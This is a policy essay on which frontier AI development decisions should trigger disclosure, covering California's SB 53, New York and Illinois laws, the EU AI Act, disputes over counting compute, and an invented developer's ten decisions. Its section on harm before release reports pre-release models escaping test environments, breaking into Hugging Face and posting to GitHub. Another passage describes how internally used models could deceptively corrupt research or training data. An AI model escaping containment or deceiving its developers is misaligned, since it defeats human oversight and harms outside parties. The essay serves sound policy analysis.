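# When frontier AI developers should have to disclose major development decisions

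## Development decisions and the problem of saying what a new model is

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each makes a great many technical decisions a year, such as starting and stopping training runs, replacing one version of a model with another, adjusting filters, connecting models to new software and rewriting the instructions that steer them. Most of these decisions don't matter to anyone outside the company. But a few bring a much stronger capability into use or make a severe harm, such as a large cyberattack, more likely, and outsiders may learn of them late or not at all.

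California, New York and the European Union now require some disclosure from frontier AI developers. Lawmakers and researchers still disagree about which decisions developers should have to disclose, and when. Some would require disclosure when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, and some would require it earlier, such as when training starts or when the company first uses the model internally. Others would require it for any major decision, whatever the developer calls it, or would rely on voluntary and confidential reporting. Evaluating these proposals requires understanding how developers make models and why it is hard to say when a changed model counts as a new one.

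### How developers make and change a model

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture that determines how those numbers turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development as a series of stages that overlap in practice.

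Pretraining is usually the most expensive stage. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the model, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training then refines. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks and adjusts its weights to favour outputs that earn a reward, either from human raters or from an automatic check of, for example, code. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

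Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is the usual measure of development effort. Pretraining once took about 99 percent of this compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) report in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that by mid-2025 industry observers put the share of post-training at 10 to 20 percent, and many expected it to grow.

Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training. Each saved state is a checkpoint, and the model a customer uses online under a product name is one checkpoint from a long series. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a model's knowledge as a snapshot of its current weights. Developers change the weights in large steps before deployment, and conversations with users do not change them. If researchers achieve continual learning, in which the weights keep changing during use, a deployed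 model will no longer have one fixed set of weights.

Checkpoints also complicate the compute figure. Training runs routinely fail and restart from an earlier checkpoint, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the repeated work should count twice. They also ask whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data with another model, or to test an experimental technique that brought no gain. Each question has several defensible answers, so two states with the same threshold could apply it differently.

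A developer can also make a model from another model through distillation, which trains a "student" on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation spreads capability cheaply, but it cannot advance the frontier because it needs an existing teacher.

Much of what a user meets lies outside the weights altogether. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers, kept 37 of them for their definitions, and also went through more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. The definitions, they found, are often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly at the boundary between a model and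 a system. They propose that the trained parameters and the architecture make up the model, and that everything else belongs to the system. Four of these other components recur in debates about disclosure:

- Inference compute is the computing power that a trained model uses each time it runs. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, developers have built models that work through long intermediate steps before answering, and more time for those steps reliably improves the results on many tasks.
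- A harness, also called scaffolding, is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. With a harness a model can operate as an agent, which carries out a long task with little supervision.
- Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests or answers, and checks on who may use a model at all.
- A system prompt is a standing text instruction that the developer places ahead of whatever the user types.

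Deployment means putting a model to use. External deployment gives customers or the public access. Internal deployment is the developer's use of a model in its own work, which now includes writing code, generating training data and testing other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that an internally deployed model may be a fine-tuned or distilled relative of a public one, or the public model itself. Internal use can also begin before development ends. Anthropic has disclosed that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's development. Outsiders learn such things mainly from system cards, documents developers publish about a model's capabilities, test results and safeguards, usually when they release it.

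Agents make it even harder to divide development into distinct stages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the standard life-cycle stages suited systems whose development, validation and deployment were fairly separate. Tests before deployment are also a weak guide to how an agent will behave in use.

### Why no point marks a new model

A duty to disclose each new model requires a test for whether a model is new. The obvious tests are based on a model's name, weights, ancestry or behaviour, and each has problems.

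Developers choose model names for commercial reasons, and may give one model two names or a new name to a repackaged one. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open only to vetted customers. In *Why Do AI Model Releases Keep Coming?* (in Arabic), the journalist Mark Sullivan (2026) reports that by late September 2026 Anthropic had released eight flagship models in the year and OpenAI six. He found that many of these releases repackaged or repriced earlier flagships, and that the interval between wholly new ones had barely changed. Developers also sometimes put a newer checkpoint behind an old name, so customers see no release.

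A change in the weights may be a firmer test of whether a model is new, but it does not track how much the model has improved. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sorts modifications roughly by whether they alter the weights. It counts fine-tuning, distillation, unlearning (removing particular information), pruning (cutting away parts) and quantisation (storing the weights with less precision) as changes to the model, but not better prompts, a new harness or different ways of sampling answers. Pruning and quantisation most likely make a model worse, however, while a change that leaves the weights alone can bring a large gain.

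News Anyway's *AI Lab Product Releases Accelerate* (2026) relays OpenAI's own figures for its GPT-5.6 Sol model on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn real software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Sol succeeded on 24.9 percent of tasks with a two-hour limit and 33.7 percent with a six-hour limit. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had peaked at 15.1 percent. On this one benchmark, tripling the time limit raised Sol's score by 8.8 points, almost as much as the 9.8 points between GPT-5.5's peak and Sol's two-hour score.

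The amount of retraining is no better a guide to whether a model is new. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law-firm commentary, mentions institutions that fine-tuned openly available models with modest datasets and little compute, and quickly and materially changed what the models could do.

The European Commission, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, identifies a model by the pretraining run it came from. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that distillation, quantisation and the merging of weights make it "difficult to clearly delineate a model". The Commission therefore counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pretraining run and includes everything the same provider later does to the model. The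 guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement of the Act on them. This approach is workable because a large pretraining run is easy to identify. Its drawback is that a model can change a great deal over the years and legally remain the same model. The Commission partly makes up for this by expecting thorough risk assessment "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model", but this leaves open which decisions are key.

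California's legislature took a different approach in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024), the bill's final text treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The same training run by the same company would thus have continued an existing model under the EU's rules and created a new one under California's. Both rules are conventions that drafters adopted for a purpose, so neither is mistaken.

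*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a developer that owns a model just below a compute threshold and wants a better one. The developer could train a successor from scratch and cross the threshold. It could instead fine-tune the old model with an amount of compute that is below the threshold by itself but above it when added to the original training compute. Whether the developer then has any obligations depends on whether the chosen convention counts both amounts toward one model.

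The remaining option is to judge whether a model is new by its behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose ways to measure how far an altered model's behaviour has moved from the original's, but they leave the cut-off to policymakers. In their view, there is "no objective and meaningful choice" of the point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. They compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. The comparison is apt, but regulators also have to worry that a developer's test results for the original model may no longer hold for the altered one. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) makes this point about fine-tuned models in high-risk uses, where EU law requires a declared level of accuracy. Because one checkpoint does not describe the next version, the paper treats that accuracy as a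 property of the training recipe.

### Four kinds of decision and five parts of a trigger

If it is hard to say what counts as a new model, it may be better to base disclosure on developers' decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that large developers disclose their major decisions, and the kinds of decision they list can be grouped into four. A developer can train a model, either from scratch or from an older base. It can release a model to people outside the company. It can change a model already in use, or the settings and safeguards around it. It can also integrate an existing model into a new system, including one for its own staff. These categories overlap. Distilling a small model and selling it involves both training and release, and replacing a checkpoint can be both a change and effectively a release. Here, a major development decision means any of these decisions that is likely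 to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial marginal risk of severe harm.

To attach a duty to such decisions, lawmakers must write a trigger, the event or condition that makes the duty apply. Any trigger has to settle five things.

Drafters of a disclosure rule must decide who is covered. A model-based trigger depends on a property of a model, such as its training compute. An entity-based trigger depends on a property of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause, for example, applies to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. Drafters must also choose which event counts, whether the start of a training run, the first internal use, a release or a later change. They must set how large the event has to be, measured in FLOP, test scores or some broader judgement of risk, and how early the developer has to report, whether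 before the event or after it. Finally, they must decide who is told, which could be the public, a regulator or an outside auditor under a duty of confidence.

Training compute suits early reporting because, as LawAI notes, a developer can estimate it before a run begins. A gain in capability is closer to what people worry about, but *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) observes that nobody can assess it until the developer has made the modification. Waiting to measure capability therefore gives up some warning time, so a rule that requires early notice has to rely on a forecast or a proxy.

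Who should receive a disclosure also depends on when it is made. News of a pretraining run is valuable to competitors well before the model's release. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that developers first give such sensitive details to auditors and regulators, then publish them after a short delay.

### Capability gain and marginal risk

A capability gain is an increase in what a model or system can do. Marginal risk is the risk a decision adds beyond what would exist without it. The two often rise together, and most legal definitions rely on this. According to LawAI, compute serves as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk.

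A model's risk can change without a change in its capabilities, as when a developer removes a safeguard. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying abilities as Claude Fable 5.2, but vetted customers can use it for cybersecurity work that Fable's safeguards would block. A test of the underlying model would show no gain in capability, yet the risk of misuse may be higher, by an amount that depends on how well Anthropic vets its customers. Retraining can have a similar effect. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a model's propensities, and with them its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same.

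Some definitions are written to disregard safeguards. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, classified a model as dangerous based on its abilities, even if the developer had added protections against misuse. This is sensible because users sometimes defeat protections, but it also means that relaxing a safeguard later does not change the model's classification.

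Marginal risk is also hard to judge because it depends on the choice of baseline. A new model that is good at cyberattacks may add a lot of risk compared with the developer's previous product, but little compared with a rival's model that anyone can already download. Developers have an incentive to use the second comparison. If several of them do, each can describe the risk it adds as small while the total risk rises.

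### Ten decisions at an invented developer

The later arguments share a running example, an invented company called Larkfield. It is a frontier developer by any of the usual definitions, and in one year it makes the ten decisions in the table below. Where a decision belongs to more than one kind, the table gives the main one.

| No. | Larkfield's decision | Main kind | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
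| 1 | Starts a pretraining run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Train | New weights from scratch, which nobody uses yet |
| 2 | Starts a large reinforcement-learning run on an old base model | Train | New weights on an old foundation |
| 3 | Lets an unreleased model work as an agent inside the company | Integrate | Same weights, with access to Larkfield's own code and infrastructure |
| 4 | Releases a new flagship | Release | Customers gain access to a stronger model |
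| 5 | Swaps in a newer checkpoint under the same name | Change | New weights, old name |
| 6 | Releases a small distilled model | Release | A cheaper model with part of the flagship's ability |
| 7 | Connects an existing model to a new agent harness | Integrate | Same weights, new tools and memory |
| 8 | Raises a model's inference budget tenfold | Change | Same weights, more computing power per task |
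| 9 | Relaxes a cyber safeguard for chosen customers | Change | Same weights and abilities, fewer refusals |
| 10 | Changes the tone of the system prompt | Change | Same weights and abilities, a different manner |

Most of these have close counterparts at real companies. OpenAI's o1 owed its gains to heavy reinforcement learning, the method in decision 2. Decision 6 is more significant than it sounds. OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber are counterparts to decision 9. During testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI offers it only to approved security customers, as PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

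The descriptions don't say how much each decision will matter, because Larkfield often would not know at the time. The new checkpoint in decision 5 might fix a formatting fault or make the model far better at breaking into computers. The harness in decision 7 might add nothing. Decision 10 is on the list because it shouldn't matter to any regulator, and a rule that required Larkfield to report it would also cover almost everything else the company does.

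## The case for disclosure when a new or substantially modified model is released

The simplest time for a developer to disclose information about a model is when it releases the model. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, before or when it deploys the model. Governor Newsom signed the Act in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

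Much of the case for requiring disclosure at release is practical. A release has a date, and the developer usually advertises it, so anyone can visit the company's website and see whether it has posted a report. Outsiders have no similar way to check disclosures about the start of a training run or a change to a model's inference budget. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. This complaint is fair, and it supports attaching the duty to an event that reporters and customers can see.

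Release is also when most outsiders become exposed to a model. The people who could misuse it, until then mainly the developer's own staff, now include customers or, if the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power. By then the developer has finished most of its tests and can report results instead of forecasts. Competitors will soon find out what the model can do anyway, so a report at release gives away fewer secrets than an earlier one.

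Developers already write such reports. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The Act lets a system card serve as the report, so the extra work is small. The duty prevents companies from quietly dropping the practice when competition gets harder.

This modesty probably helped the bill pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding ones failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 53 came out of a year of rethinking after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) recount in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that critics had attacked the earlier bill for creating new liability for harms, requiring developers to be able to shut models down, and making cloud companies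 verify their customers' identities. SB 53's passage doesn't show that release is the right moment for disclosure, but a modest law at least produces some information, which a failed bill does not.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, gives a more principled reason for starting modestly. Lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave society exposed. On this account, SB 53 is partly a way to collect evidence for later laws. Release reports suit that purpose because they arrive regularly and must cover the same topics each time.

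A release duty also benefits companies because they know in advance what they have to produce and by when. By contrast, ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases based on unspecified criteria.

### What SB 53 requires at release

The Act's definitions rest mainly on training compute. The California Department of Technology reproduces them and must review them every year. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or begun training such a model and has used or intends to use that much compute on it. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates,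 had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Counting all training stages together prevents developers from evading the threshold by taking a model just under it and improving that model with fine-tuning runs that are each too small to count. It also means a model can become a frontier model long after pretraining.

The Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A developer can therefore send a model to outside testers without publishing a report, and its own use of the model, however heavy, is not deployment either. A limited preview is harder to classify because a company might describe it as a release to a few customers or as a test with their help. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency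 In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, advises them to identify every use that might count as deployment.

Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) carries the text of the release duty itself. Every frontier developer must publish:

- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output it supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use
- the company's website and a way for people to contact it

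A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

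The list does not require a developer to disclose how it trained the model, how much compute it used, or how much more the model can do than its predecessor. A developer could therefore state in a complete report that it had assessed the risk of cyberattacks and considered it acceptable, without mentioning that a new training method had produced a large jump in ability. System cards often contain far more than the minimum, but the developer decides how much more to include.

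The developer may also publish the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so outsiders may get no time to prepare. A hospital could learn that a new model is good at finding software vulnerabilities at the same time as people who want to attack the hospital. Supporters of disclosure at release need not consider this a flaw, because they want a public record rather than a system of permission, but it does limit what the report can achieve.

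### Who decides whether a modification is substantial

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires each large frontier developer to describe in its safety framework how it determines when a modification is big enough to need a report, so the developer both writes the test and applies it. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a legal commentary, also says the framework has to cover when a model counts as substantially modified.

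This arrangement has some merit. The developer knows its models best, and it must review its framework at least once a year, which is more often than most legislatures revise a statute. The Act also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework or face a civil penalty, so a precise test would bind the company that wrote it. But this gives the company a reason to write a vague test. If it promises a new report after changes it considers significant, rather than after any 5-point gain on a named cyber benchmark, it can hardly break its promise.

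Smaller frontier developers must also report on a substantially modified model, but only large frontier developers have to publish a framework, so a company with revenue of $500 million or less has no required place to define "substantially modified." The similar phrase "material modification" doesn't settle the meaning. The Act uses it for changes to the framework itself, and DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act doesn't define it there. "Other material modifications" also appears in the rule about which compute counts toward 10²⁶. A company could reasonably interpret the wording differently in each place.

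Only one of Larkfield's ten decisions, releasing the new flagship (decision 4), clearly requires a release report under SB 53. The two training runs (1 and 2) and the use of an unreleased model inside the company (3) involve no deployment. The change in tone (10) wouldn't count as a substantial modification under any sensible test.

The small distilled model (6) needs a report only if it is a frontier model. If Larkfield trained it with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the compute used to train its teacher doesn't count, it isn't a frontier model, regardless of its capabilities. A September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

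The other four decisions are the newer checkpoint (5), the agent harness (7), the tenfold inference budget (8) and the relaxed cyber safeguard (9). Whether they count as substantial modifications depends on how Larkfield's framework defines the term. If the definition is based on results on capability tests, the harness and the inference budget might qualify. If it is based on the amount of retraining, only the checkpoint could. A definition based on the risk of misuse might cover the relaxed safeguard. Any of these definitions would meet the requirement to describe a method.

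Anthropic's successive proposals for federal law have used different wordings. *The need for transparency in frontier AI* called for developers to update a system card if they "substantially revised" the model. When Anthropic presented its compliance framework for SB 53, it wrote of models that were "substantially modified". In its June 2026 proposal, Anthropic (2026) asked for a system card whenever a developer releases a covered model or adds "a major new capability". The June wording depends on a change's effect rather than its size, which is closer to what outsiders care about. However, someone still has to decide what is major, and the wording does not cover removing a safeguard, since that adds no capability.

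### New York and Illinois

Of the three state laws, only SB 53 has been in effect for most of a year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, Kodama and Chen (2026) describe it as quite similar to SB 53. It differs mainly in giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and in requiring more detailed frameworks. The extra detail might lead developers to specify more exactly which modifications need a report, depending on what New York's officials accept.

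Illinois followed with SB 315, and by August 2026 ARI counted three states that had enacted statutes on frontier safety frameworks. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers describe the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by SB 53. Since developers generally release a model nationwide at once, they will probably try to satisfy all three states with one report. That report would have to meet the strictest state's requirement on each point, and a dispute over what counts as "substantially modified" in one state would affect what developers do in the others.

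A pending lawsuit could weaken all three laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported in July 2026 on SpaceXAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. The company, formerly xAI, argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. A lower court refused to suspend the law, and the case went to a federal appeals court.

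Much depends on how closely the judges examine such laws. SpaceXAI wants strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard, which few disclosure requirements would survive. The lower court applied an intermediate standard, and California is asking for the more lenient "rational basis" test. A broad ruling for SpaceXAI on free speech could endanger SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The company also argues that AB 2013 destroys its property in trade secrets and is unconstitutionally vague. Transformer expects a ruling on either of those grounds to threaten other transparency laws less. Even so, a law that doesn't define "substantially modified" seems open to a vagueness challenge.

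### The European Union's different answer

The European Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle, so whether a modification creates a new model matters less to a European regulator. The provider's duties for the existing model continue through each change. They include keeping technical documentation up to date and giving it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

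According to Kodama and Chen, any company that used at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model deployed in the EU must meet the AI Act's safety requirements unless the AI Office grants a waiver. This threshold is a tenth of California's. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of a Code of Practice that sets out how to comply, and the Commission planned to start enforcing the rules in August 2026. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, must show compliance another way. Under the Commission's guidelines, these companies may receive more requests for information, including about modifications to their models "throughout their entire lifecycle".

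A regulator with this power could ask about a checkpoint that a company released under an existing model's name, which in California might never appear in a report, but the public would not see the answer. The EU's approach covers more model changes than SB 53 does, but much of the information it produces stays between the company and the regulator. The same is true of notifications under the EU AI Act, which can be required before release.

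The Code requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A developer could also use a similar comparison of risks to define "substantially modified".

The Commission doesn't want to treat every company that fine-tunes another developer's model as a provider, so its guidelines do so only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original model.

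Larkfield's decision 2, a reinforcement-learning run on an old base model, can serve as an example. Suppose the base model took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the new run takes 3 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The run uses 3/8, or 37.5 percent, of the original compute, which is above one third. What follows depends on who carries it out:

| Who carries out the run | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
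| Larkfield | Still the same model, and Larkfield's existing duties continue | The total passes 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model and Larkfield owes a report when it deploys it |
| Another company, using weights that Larkfield published | Becomes the provider of the modified model | Has used only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP itself, so on this run alone it is not a frontier developer and owes no report |

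The EU treats the run as a new start only when an outsider carries it out, and California only when Larkfield does. The outsider's model can exceed California's threshold without requiring a release report there from anyone. If the outsider had used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 25 percent, it would have stayed below the EU's threshold.

The one-third rule depends on information that developers often keep secret. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines set the threshold for a model with systemic risk at one third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In the example, the threshold based on Larkfield's actual compute would be about 2.7 × 10²⁵, eight times higher. A company that can't find out or estimate Larkfield's compute would thus become a provider after a much smaller modification than a company that can.

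The larger problem with the one-third rule is that a modification using little compute can matter a great deal, as it did with some fine-tuned open models. Removing a model's safeguards may also take very little compute. The Commission calls the rule indicative, so it can consider other evidence, but a company that wants certainty will still look mainly at the compute threshold.

### Disputes over counting compute

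California's and the EU's rules both need a figure for training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can define one clearly enough. Their questions about synthetic data and failed runs may sound like accounting details, but they can decide whether a model needs a report. Suppose Larkfield uses computing power on a new model as follows:

| Activity | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
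| The training that produced the final weights | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | 7.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating synthetic training data with another model | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Work that Larkfield lost in crashes and repeated | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁶ |
| An experimental technique that brought no gain | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

On the narrowest count, the model is well below California's threshold. It exceeds the threshold only if the count includes the synthetic data plus the repeated work, the failed experiment or both. SB 53's definition refers to the original training run and later modifications, but doesn't mention any of these three items.

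Continual learning would be more troublesome. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether all the compute used to run a deployed model should count as training compute if the model keeps learning from its use. If it did, a popular model would pass any threshold simply because many people used it, and training compute would no longer separate capable models from weak ones. A rule could instead count only periods in which the weights change a lot, but someone would have to decide how much change is enough. Continual learning would also undermine the release duty, because when a model changes a little every day, there is no obvious date on which a developer has deployed a modified version.

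Their hardest case concerns AI systems that do AI research. A developer might use a frontier model to discover a much more efficient architecture, then train a new model on it with compute below the threshold. The new model may be more capable than the old one, but it was trained with too little compute to count as a frontier model. A legislator could extend coverage to it because a covered model helped design it. The legislator would then have to decide how large the covered model's contribution must be compared with that of the human researchers, and whether the law also covers models built on the next architecture if the new model helps discover it.

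Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a legal rule must settle each of these questions clearly while training methods keep changing, though they don't claim the questions are unanswerable. They also expect companies to arrange their accounts to keep a model just below the threshold. Regulators might respond by auditing training practices, which would be expensive for everyone and make no one safer.

Part of the reply is that legislators can choose what counts. Under a recital in the EU AI Act, training compute includes compute used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. That settles the question of synthetic data. The wording also suggests that a failed technique counts, because it was intended to enhance capabilities, and that continual learning after deployment does not. Other answers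 are arguable, but a company could apply these.

Disputes over how to count training compute also matter less for the largest developers. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained a single model above the threshold, and the leading companies would meet that test under any plausible way of counting failed runs. The disputes can still affect whether a particular smaller model needs a report. That gap matters because small distilled models and models with efficient new architectures are the most likely to be more capable than their compute suggests.

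California also requires its Department of Technology to recommend to the Legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The Department must consider similar thresholds elsewhere, the views of interested parties, whether a company can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It took public comments until 1 June 2026.

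The review is a limited answer because the Department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature must then pass. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust definitions by regulation, but legislators removed this power, according to the Assembly's analysis. The Department's criteria also favour a simple number that a company can calculate in advance, such as training compute. The review doesn't have to cover the phrase "substantially modified", even though it determines how the Act treats most changes to existing models.

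Another response is to rely less on compute. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which researchers wrote for Newsom in 2025, recommended thresholds that officials can update and that also account for a model's capabilities, number of commercial users and level of risk (summarised in Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*). Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and base the trigger on the developer rather than the model. SB 53's revenue test is a small step in that direction, but it only determines how much a frontier developer must disclose. Whether a release report is required still depends on each model's compute.

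I think a competent drafter could settle most of these accounting questions, and no single one would defeat the case for disclosure at release. A more serious worry is that compute may be losing its connection with capability. In a working draft, Caputo (2025) explains that pretraining suited regulators well because they could track the resources companies needed for it and roughly forecast a model's capabilities from scaling laws, which relate a model's inputs to its performance. He sees growing evidence that this period is ending. If he is right, even an exact count of compute would become less useful to regulators each year.

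### Developers' record since January 2026

Only one public dispute about a release under SB 53 has drawn much attention. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the Act by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group did not accuse OpenAI of failing to publish a report, and OpenAI had published a system card for the model. The company told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". No ruling on the allegation appears to be public.

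There also seems to have been no public complaint that a developer released a model without the required report. For new flagships, this is fairly good evidence of compliance, because journalists, researchers and rivals read the system cards closely and would probably notice if a major model came out without one.

Public disclosures are very weak evidence of how developers handle modified models. A developer that changes a model, applies its own test and concludes that the change was not substantial doesn't have to tell anyone, so outsiders can't count how often this happens or judge whether the developer was right. Developers must often have to decide whether a change is substantial, since many of the year's flagships were repackaged versions of earlier ones and developers also change models without announcing a release.

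The law could also ask developers to publish a short list of the modifications they found too minor to report, with a sentence explaining why for each. This small addition would make the record easier to judge. Developers would still decide what to report, but a customer who noticed a sudden change in a model could check whether the company had considered it.

### Harm before release

The argument from exposure assumes that outsiders are mostly safe from a model until its developer releases it. Events in July 2026 cast doubt on this. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the breach triggered no disclosure rule. KQED reported that another pre-release OpenAI model had escaped its isolated environment and posted to GitHub,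 a site where programmers share code, and that OpenAI had paused the model.

A release report could not have warned anyone about these models, because OpenAI had not released them. A supporter of release disclosure can answer that accidents call for better incident reporting, not an earlier report on every model. SB 53 already requires incident reports, but only for narrow categories. Kodama and Chen summarise these as deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from stolen weights, catastrophic risks that materialise, and models that deceptively subvert their developer's controls. A break-in at another company's servers may fit none of them.

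OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, responded by asking California to extend the law to models still in training. On 18 November 2026 Newsom published recommendations that go further. The state would set baseline standards, expand incident reporting and require independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026). These are still proposals for legislation. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes them as an attempt to close a gap in federal oversight.

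## The case for disclosure before release, when training or internal use begins

The argument for earlier disclosure is that a model can do harm from its developer's own computers before it is released. For example, OpenAI had not released the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A duty that begins at release doesn't cover this earlier period, which can be long because a developer may train a model for months, use it internally for months more and never release it.

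Models can also be stolen before release. The weights are worth stealing as soon as training has made them capable, and someone who copies them early gets the capability without the filters the developer would have put around a product. California's SB 53 partly reflects this risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Act in a database of AI laws, shows that the Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Large developers must also describe how they secure unreleased weights.

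Internal use can speed up AI research. Charnock and colleagues use the term "privileged tasks" for work that shapes a developer's own research or infrastructure, such as generating training data or evaluating other models. A model that did this work deceptively could distort safety research, leave exploitable flaws in the company's code or corrupt the data that trains its successor. If it did the work well, the next model might arrive sooner than outsiders expect. Anthropic has said its staff were four times as productive on average when they used Mythos Preview. This is the company's own figure, but if it is even roughly right, a developer that keeps its best model to itself gains an advantage that isn't disclosed in any release report.

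Early disclosure would also give officials more time to respond. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that government security experts who learn of a new cyber or biological capability could propose further tests or other measures. They could still propose these after release, but by then attackers may be using the model.

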